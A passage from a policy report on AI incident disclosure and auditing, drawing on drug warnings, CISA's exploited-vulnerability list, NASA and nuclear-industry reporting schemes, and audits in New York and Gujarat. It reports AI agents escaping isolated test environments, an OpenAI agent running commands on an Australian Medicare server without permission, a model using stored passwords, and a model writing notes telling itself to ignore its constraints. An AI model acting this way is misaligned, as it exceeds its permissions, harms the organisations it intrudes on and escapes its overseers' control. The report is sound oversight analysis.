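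The proposed duty would require developers to notify the Australian government, which in this case was also the victim. When an agent entered a private company's server, the company would hear about it only if the developer chose to tell it or an official passed on the report. Parliament could fix this by requiring developers to notify the affected organisation and the government at the same time.

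The review also recommends that officials explore a safe harbour for companies that report incidents and consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Piper Alderman notes that the ministers' announcement did not mention a safe harbour. If parliament creates the offence without one, a company's lawyers will have good reason to delay a notice until they have checked every sentence.

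Other recommendations concern the agencies that receive warnings. The government will clarify when and to whom agencies must report incidents, train their staff in AI and reduce the number of systems reachable from the internet. The Home Affairs department has ordered a government-wide stocktake of vulnerable systems by March 2027, iTnews reports. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to the government's better-protected open-data site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

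Services Australia had problems handling incidents before this one. In 2024 the national audit office found the design of its procedures for managing and responding to incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations, as ANAO records. A later audit examined 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them, or 71%, the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's delay was shorter, at 29 days, but the comparison is not quite fair to the agency, because its reports went to a regulator, whereas OpenAI was delaying a warning that the victim could have used.

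### What operators receive routinely

Operators also need safety information before anything goes wrong. The EU AI Act provides for this through two kinds of document. Instructions for use accompany AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants. Downstream documentation goes to companies that build general-purpose models into their own AI systems.

| | Instructions for use | Downstream documentation |
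|---|---|---|
| Writer | The provider of a high-risk system | The developer of a general-purpose model |
| Reader | Operators of the system | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems |
| Purpose and terms | Intended purpose, and the provider's contact details | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, acceptable uses and licence |
| Performance | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could reduce them | Not on the minimum list |
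| Risks | Known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Not on the minimum list |
| Human control | How people should oversee the system and, where applicable, interpret its output | Not on the minimum list |
| Technical details | Hardware, maintenance, updates and, where relevant, input data and how to collect and read the logs | Architecture, size, input and output formats, how the model connects to other software, and the type and origin of its training data |
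| Start date | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for models already on the market |

The postponement to December 2027 also covers operators' duties. Operators will have to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator that has reason to think the system is dangerous will have to stop using it and tell the provider. Providers will have to tell operators when they correct a system that breaks the Act's rules.

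The security manager at the invented hospital group would probably receive neither document. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for prioritising emergency patients but not billing software. If a software company built the model into the billing system, the downstream documentation would go to that company, which would have to pass on anything the hospital needed. If the hospital's own engineers built it in, they would have a stronger claim to the documentation, but the minimum list covers file formats more than searches for stored passwords.

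The Act also requires downstream documentation to give readers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A lawyer could argue that a tendency to use stolen passwords is a limitation and so belongs in the documentation. Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice also promise to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days, but an engineer who doesn't know about the behaviour won't think to ask.

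Developers must keep downstream documentation up to date, but the Act sets no deadline for alerting readers to a change. A company could comply by updating page 40 of the documentation the day it discovered a dangerous behaviour, and nobody at a hospital using the system might notice. Urgent findings therefore need a separate warning.

### The cisapride letters

Sending a warning to every relevant professional can still achieve very little. Cisapride, a drug for severe heartburn, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strengthened the boxed warning on the label, the most serious kind it uses, to say that these people should not take the drug. The manufacturer also wrote to doctors and other health professionals.

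*Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescribing in the year before the warning with prescribing in the year after. The study used the medical records of two managed-care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. For each patient who took cisapride, it checked whether the new label advised against the drug for that patient.

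| Patients | Should not have had cisapride, year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed-care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed-care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

In the Medicaid programme, 60% of patients on cisapride were at known risk before the warning and 58% after it. The fall was also small among patients who started the drug after the warning, so doctors' reluctance to change an established treatment does not explain the result. Smalley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's action made no material difference.

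The study had no comparison group, so even the two-point fall could have had another cause. The fall may also slightly understate the response, because the total number of patients on cisapride dropped by about 10%, from 24,840 to 22,459, and some doctors may have stopped prescribing the drug altogether. Neither point changes the main finding that a large share of the patients still taking cisapride should not have been taking it, according to its label.

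The records show what doctors prescribed but not why. The most likely problem is that the warning came long before the decision. A doctor read the letter once, if at all, and months later had to remember a long list of medicines and illnesses with a patient in the room. A second doctor might prescribe a drug that is dangerous with cisapride without knowing that the patient took it. An alert on the pharmacist's screen as she fills the prescription is therefore more likely to work than another letter.

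By the end of 1999 the FDA had received 80 reports of deaths associated with cisapride, and most of the reported heart problems involved people with known risk factors. The manufacturer withdrew the drug from general sale in the United States in 2000.

An AI developer that emails every customer about a dangerous behaviour could easily repeat this failure. An engineer may read the email in March and connect the model to a new system in June. A warning on the settings page where she grants the model access would appear when she needs it, and the developer could make her confirm there that she has removed any stored passwords before she can continue.

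### A short list with deadlines

Cybersecurity has a more encouraging record. Organisations hear about tens of thousands of new software vulnerabilities a year and cannot fix them all at once. In November 2021 the US agency CISA began publishing a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a vulnerability only if it has an official identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and organisations can take a clear action in response. CISA said at the launch that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities.

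A binding directive accompanying the list normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a vulnerability with an identifier from 2021 or later and six months to fix an older one. CISA could set a shorter deadline. Agencies had to report their progress, while everyone else could use the list as advice.

In September 2023, when the list had passed 1,000 entries, CISA reported that listed vulnerabilities were repaired an average of nine days faster than others, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' systems from outside and sells security ratings, found a median repair time of 174 days for listed vulnerabilities and 621 days for others. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines.

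These figures don't isolate the effect of the list. Vulnerabilities that attackers are already using attract news coverage and pressure from software makers, so organisations would probably have fixed many of them sooner anyway. The comparison between federal agencies and other organisations is more informative about deadlines, because both could read the list but only the agencies had to meet its deadlines. However, CISA also scans the agencies' systems and helps them with repairs. The evidence suggests that a short list with deadlines speeds up repairs, but it is much weaker on how much the deadlines contribute.

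A median of 174 days is also very slow for a flaw that attackers are using, and AI is likely to leave defenders less time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between discovering a vulnerability and using it in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. CISA found in 2021 that attackers had used half of the exploited vulnerabilities within two days of disclosure, so Burke's figure of two and a half years must measure something different. On either measure, a two-week deadline leaves systems exposed for a long time.

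A similar list for AI could be limited to behaviours that have occurred outside a test and that operators can do something about. It could include "The model uses passwords it finds on the machine", with an instruction to remove them, but would leave out "The model might deceive its overseers" until somebody could say what an operator should do about it. A list that included every worrying test result would soon have too many items for anyone to remember, as the cisapride label did.

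A government could require its own departments to act on such a list, as the United States did. A developer cannot order its customers to act, but it can announce a date when it will act itself. For example, it might tell customers that from 1 March the model will lose access to stored passwords unless they switch this access back on. This would also protect customers who never open the message, though software would stop working for some of them.

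### A model warning notice

OpenAI could have sent Services Australia the notice below on 13 August, since it had recorded the intrusion by 12 August at the latest. Most of the facts come from OpenAI's actual email and the later timeline. The contact, the attachment and the promised update are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Chief information security officer, Services Australia, by telephone and then by email. Copy to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. |
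| Affected system | The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and the server it runs on. |
| What happened | One of our AI models entered this server without permission on 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am Canberra time, during an internal test. It used the public reporting page to make the server carry out its commands. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. |
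| What is unknown | We have found no sign that the model reached personal records or passwords, or that it still has access, but we have checked only our own records. We do not know whether anyone else has used the same flaw. |
| Action needed | Take the reporting page offline. Save the server's logs from 18 June onwards. Look for the test file named in the attached evidence. |
| Deadline | Today, 13 August. The flaw may still be open, and your systems may soon delete the June logs. |
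| Named contact | Ana Torres, incident lead, on the direct line below at any hour. To check that this message is genuine, call the number on our website and ask for her. |
| Next update | Friday 14 August at 5 pm Canberra time, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The account begins with the intrusion so that a hurried reader won't mistake the message for a routine tip-off. The limits of OpenAI's own check also matter, because a reader could take "no evidence of access to patient records" to mean that no records were accessed, even though nobody has looked at the server's side.

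An unexpected email to an agency with instructions to shut down a server looks a lot like fraud. The telephone call, the attached evidence and the separate number give the agency three ways to check it. The agency can also safely comply before it finishes checking, since researchers can manage without a statistics page for a few days. A developer asking a hospital to switch off its patient records would need stronger evidence, or would have to suggest a less disruptive step instead, such as blocking a single connection.

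The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare should also have received a notice, even though the agent failed to get its non-public data. That notice could have been shorter, with the time and method of the attempt and a request to check the logs. Marles later described the agent's contact with the other Australian websites as apparently "entirely normal", and the institute is best placed to check this.

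The same parts work for a warning to an operator, but the developer may have to reach thousands of operators at once. It needs a security contact for every customer, so it should collect one when the customer signs up and check it regularly, because people change jobs. For the hospital group, the affected system would be the machine that connects the model to the billing software, the action would be to clear the stored passwords, and the deadline would be the morning of the rollout.

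## Sharing incidents and near misses between developers

A warning to one developer's customers does not help the customers of a rival whose models have the same fault, so the rival needs to hear about the fault too. The rival can often do more with a technical report than any other reader, because it has similar models and test environments, and staff who can try to repeat the failure within days. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

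Outside researchers also find faults that several developers share. An attack that works on one model will often work on others, so a researcher may need to report it to a dozen organisations. Filling in all their forms can take a day or more, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* points out. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central organisation that would sort these reports and pass them to everyone affected.

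### Why rivals hesitate

Hoefer notes that a report candid enough to help a rival could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A rival could also leak the report to embarrass the company, and anyone who stole it could use it to attack safeguards that still have the weakness it describes.

Competition law is another concern because it restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Describing how an agent escaped is very different from price-fixing, and in 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause legal problems. Jointly deciding to delay a release would be legally riskier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety standards. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests,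 according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

A developer gains little from reporting its own failures, because the benefit goes to its rivals. Suppose six developers each have one failure a year that the others could learn from. Sharing a failure costs the developer that had it $1 million in expected legal and reputational damage and saves each of the other five $400,000.

| What the developers do | Yearly result for a developer that shares | Yearly result for a developer that stays silent |
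|---|---|---|
| All six share | +$1.0 million | n/a |
| Five share and one stays silent | +$0.6 million | +$2.0 million |
| Nobody shares | n/a | 0 |

All six developers are better off if everyone shares, but each does best by reading the others' reports and writing none. Legal protection that cut the cost of a report to $200,000 would not fully solve this, because sharing would be worth $1.8 million, still less than the $2 million from staying silent. A sharing scheme therefore has to reward a report's author directly, as aviation does, or detect who is withholding reports, as nuclear power does.

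### Aviation: reports through NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the handling of reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

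1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened, online or by post. Contact details go on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts with aviation experience screen the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. If a hazard needs prompt attention, the analysts send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or manufacturer. They cannot order anyone to act.
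4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to fill gaps in the account.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter with a date stamp. It takes the names of people and companies out of the report and removes or blurs details, such as exact dates, that could identify them.
6. The report may then go into a public database, and NASA publishes some of the lessons in a monthly newsletter.

Pilots have a reason to report because the stamped strip can protect them from penalties. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, nor does it cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the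 agency from using the reports as evidence for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust the system. It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved, and no comparable national group of pilots went without these changes.

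The reports are also a biased sample. Pilots have more to gain from reporting errors that the FAA may already have noticed than errors nobody saw. NASA warns users not to infer from the database how common a problem is. A hundred reports of a hazard show that it probably happened at least about a hundred times, but a rise to two hundred could mean that the hazard has become more common or just that people are reporting it more often.

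A well-documented hazard can still go unfixed. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found, in data the FAA already had, that airplanes and helicopters had come extremely close to each other there 85 times in just over three years.

### Nuclear power: inspections by peers

The US nuclear industry had a similar failure of communication. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators there had never received a clear warning about the Davis-Besse event.

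The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and all of them joined. INPO analyses events at each plant and sends the lessons to the others. Roughly every two years, it also sends a team that includes staff from rival companies to inspect each plant for about two weeks. The team looks for problems, including any the plant has not reported, and checks whether the plant has acted on earlier lessons. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

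INPO keeps the grades confidential from outsiders but shares them within the industry. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president showed them to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting. An executive with a bad grade had to sit among colleagues who knew that a serious accident at his plant could turn the public against theirs. A bad grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums. The operators jointly own an insurer, so they all help to pay for an expensive accident at any one plant. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

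Rees also describes a case where peer pressure was too weak. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator shut it down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Executives presumably took INPO's private criticism more seriously after that because they knew what the regulator could do.

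Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. This is encouraging, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there is no comparison group because every operator joined INPO. Some problems were also missed during INPO's visits. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

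### What AI developers share

The closest AI equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or acting autonomously. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participants may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to design tests or improve their defences.

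The Frontier Model Forum says its members have exchanged vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals). It also says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no counts or examples of them. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

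The May 2026 escape at OpenAI would have been a good test of the agreement, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. The incident seems to fit the agreement's third category. If OpenAI shared it, Anthropic had a reason to check its own tests weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Neither company seems to have said publicly whether OpenAI shared it.

Public databases are more open, and any developer can search them for patterns. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and a monitor run by the OECD collect cases largely from news reports. Their coverage therefore depends on which stories the press chooses, and they usually include little about technical causes. They also leave out most near misses. A security executive told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published".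 He expects near misses to be the most valuable thing companies could share.

He was commenting on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026. Hugging Face helped to draft it, and Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a model. Under the draft, members would report unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, leaks of confidential information and certain near misses. They would have to report even if the AI believed it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed timetable:

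- Tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
- Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
- Report on repairs within 90 days.

In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance had more than 100 members in October, but they did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Without these four companies, SAFE would miss many of the failures it was designed to study.

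Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set rules for how developers report incidents, according to 李's Chinese-language *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" that commits them to provide early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it.

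| Channel | What has demonstrably circulated | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, jailbreaks and safety protocols, by its own account | How much, from whom, and whether it included any of the 2026 escapes |
| Public databases | Cases that reached the press | How many cases never did |
| SAFE | A draft set of rules | Whether the largest developers would take part |
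| OpenAI's own publications | Six reports of worrying behaviour, published together in September | How OpenAI chose them |

The last row may be the most useful to a rival at present. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes six cases, including one in which an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. Another developer could search its own models' notes for similar instructions the same day it learned of the case.

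### Designing a scheme for AI

The organisation that collects the reports should be able to understand them but have no power to punish the people who send them. NASA meets both conditions for aviation. Among US agencies, NIST could plausibly fill the same role for AI, since it has technical staff and is not an enforcement agency. An industry body might get more candid reports, but its members fund it, so it may hesitate to criticise them.

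As with California's annual report, there are too few frontier developers for removing names to work as well as it does in aviation, and the technical details may reveal who wrote a report. The host could write a short alert and keep the full report to itself. An invented alert based on the May escape might read:

> During a security test, a developer's agents used a service that supplies software packages to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Block this route in your own tests, and search your logs since January for unexpected connections. Tell us within a week whether you found any.

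Because anonymity is unreliable, a safe harbour matters more. In aviation, a safe harbour rewards people for reporting because the FAA might otherwise penalise them. AI laws seldom punish near misses, so regulators have few penalties to waive. Immunity would be worth more if lawmakers first made developers responsible for containing their agents. Regulators also can't stop victims from suing. Only legislation could keep a report out of private lawsuits, and it should leave the original logs available as evidence so that a developer can't protect a damaging fact by including it in a report.

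If aviation's exclusions applied to OpenAI's case, the company would have had a reason to report the May escape. The escape appears to have been inadvertent and harmed nobody, so a report within ten days, by 5 June, would have earned protection. That protection would not have covered the decision to continue the tests after staff had noticed the escape. The July attack would also have been excluded because it hurt another company, which makes it more like an accident.

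Lessons should become public once operators can use them and attackers would gain little from them. SAFE's 30 days is a reasonable default, with a fixed later date if a repair takes longer. A scheme also needs people outside the big developers to read and submit reports. Matias and Zhang point to an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models to power a worm that adapted as it spread between devices. The developer of such a model may never see what people do with it. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar point when he suggested an international pilot in October, saying that governments and businesses that use AI also see near misses.

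### Does confidentiality protect companies from scrutiny?

Confidential sharing could let companies discuss dangerous failures among themselves while customers, victims and voters know nothing. Critics can point to the nuclear industry, where a campaign group asked the federal regulator for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) reports on plant events. In 1992 an appeals court let the regulator withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily, so people who lived near the plants could not read what the operators were telling one another.

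Defenders of confidentiality can reply that many of these reports would not be written without it, so the public would lose the lessons and still have no reports to read. The FAA's first attempt and the volume of reports to NASA support this, though a pilot who fears losing a licence is in a different position from a company with a legal department. Defenders can also point out that confidentiality need only cover the report, so a regulator that learns of the same event from logs, a victim or a whistleblower can still investigate it.

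That reply is convincing only if the regulator can learn of the event. The Frontier Model Forum would send most near misses through voluntary channels and does not want sharing to trigger a duty to report, while GovAI wants mandatory rules to cover near misses. The Forum's members have a stake in this because they would have to file the mandatory reports, but the two positions could be combined. A developer could be required to send the regulator a few lines saying that an agent had escaped, and could give the technical details to the sharing scheme under legal protection. The notice to the regulator would be required whether or not the developer had shared anything, so sharing would not create a new duty.

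## Checking that disclosures are true and complete

A regulator that receives notice of an escape has only the developer's word for what happened. The notice could be false, or it could be accurate but leave out the worst part. A developer that sends no notice may have had no escapes, or it may have kept quiet about one. The regulator needs a separate check for each of these failures.

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
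|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | A developer finds that its model uses stored passwords and tells nobody | A list of who must report what, compared with what has arrived |
| False disclosure | It reports the behaviour in 0.3% of test runs when the true figure was 3% | Somebody else repeating the measurement |
| True but selective disclosure | It accurately reports twelve tests that went well and leaves this one out | Access to the full record, or an employee who knows what is missing |

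### Missing audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to score or rank people for jobs and promotions. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post the results online and tell applicants that it uses the software.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched for these documents that autumn. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking through its website and job listings as a determined applicant might.

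| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 95% of the employers had no audit that the researchers could find, but the researchers could not say that any of them had broken the law. The law covers software only if it largely decides the outcome, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. It could therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same product, and in practice each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer with no notice might not use such software, might think its software falls outside the law, might send its notices by email, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who does not know which employers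 the law covers cannot tell what a missing document means. When the researchers asked employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The state comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency in charge found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

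The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the agency's check could not have found an employer that had published nothing. The agency told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been widespread. The agency accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why it received so few complaints.

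Some missing disclosures are easier to spot in frontier AI, because there are few developers and anyone can see when a new model has no system card. But a missing incident report is as ambiguous as a missing notice in New York. One remedy is to require every developer to file a signed statement each quarter, even if only to report "no reportable incidents". Failing to file would then be a clear breach, and a developer that wanted to hide an incident would have to lie in writing. Illinois could build on a requirement that starts in January 2027, when large frontier developers must keep a current statement of their identity and contacts on file with the state.

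### Dishonest pollution audits in Gujarat

A signed statement can still be false. The usual protection is an outside auditor, but the company normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest audits.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

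The experiment covered 473 plants in two heavily polluted industrial regions, those of the state's two largest cities. For two years, a randomly chosen 233 of them had their audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
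4. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks, and as little as 35,000 to the least accurate.

The colleges also visited some plants under the old rules near the end of the experiment, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that put airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
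| Backchecks that found them there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that audits wrongly put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

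Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). But auditors had reported about 0.10 standard deviations more pollution at these plants than at the others. Someone reading only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform made pollution worse.

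The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. It came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few plants with extreme readings also increased the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. Honest reports posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

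Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

### What AI audits could copy

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer at random, and pay them from fees charged to developers. It would have to exclude auditors who had recently worked for that developer, and because specialists are scarce, the list might be short. The payment would also need to cover thorough testing, since an auditor who cannot afford to run the tests has a reason to invent results or copy them from elsewhere.

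A second team could backcheck an auditor's work by repeating a random sample of the tests. If it repeats one in five, an auditor who falsifies ten results has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them is checked. The comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a real discrepancy from chance. If an auditor reports that a model used stored passwords in 3 of 1,000 runs and the second team finds 30 in 1,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The second team must also test the same version of the model under the same conditions, so the developer has to preserve both.

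Accuracy pay is riskier because AI tests are less standardized. The Gujarat auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants with standard equipment, but two honest AI auditors may get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. Paying them to agree could encourage both to use the same weak method. Starting with assignment, central payment and backchecks would be safer, with accuracy pay added only for tests that have an agreed procedure.

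None of these reforms would catch an audit that accurately measures the wrong things. If the list of tests leaves out stored passwords, a second team working from the same list will also miss them.

### Signs of selective publication

Sometimes the published results suggest that other results are missing. The New York audits report an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

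Of the 386 ratios that *Null Compliance* counted in published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down.

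This pattern is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but does not prove that they did. A tool fails if its ratio is low for even one group, so the share of low ratios cannot be compared directly with the share of bad tools. Employers may also have stopped using their worst software. Still, they had a motive to hide bad results. Local Law 144 does not ban biased software, but a posted audit could help someone sue for discrimination. An employer that posts nothing risks at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit could cost more.

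AI developers have the same motive, as California showed when it used OpenAI's own report against the company. Their results are also harder to compare, so an outsider usually needs to see the unpublished record.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has seen part of that record at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages would have changed a reader's mind. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

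Later reviews were more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts. In another report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the same model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but a reader without METR's access would have found it harder to judge whether Anthropic had shown that.

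Anthropic revised both 2026 reports during the reviews. METR published separate reviews of the earlier and later versions, explained how they differed, and promised another update if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. Without these steps, a developer could obtain a favourable review of one draft and publish another.

METR distinguishes this kind of review from a full outside assessment, in which METR would build its own case about the risk. In a review, the developer writes the argument and supplies the evidence. The reviewer can notice a weak step or an unjustified redaction, but may never hear about a test the developer did not mention.

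The developer may also decide whether a review takes place. The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not. He thinks the Trust should request one next time.

### Six days inside OpenAI

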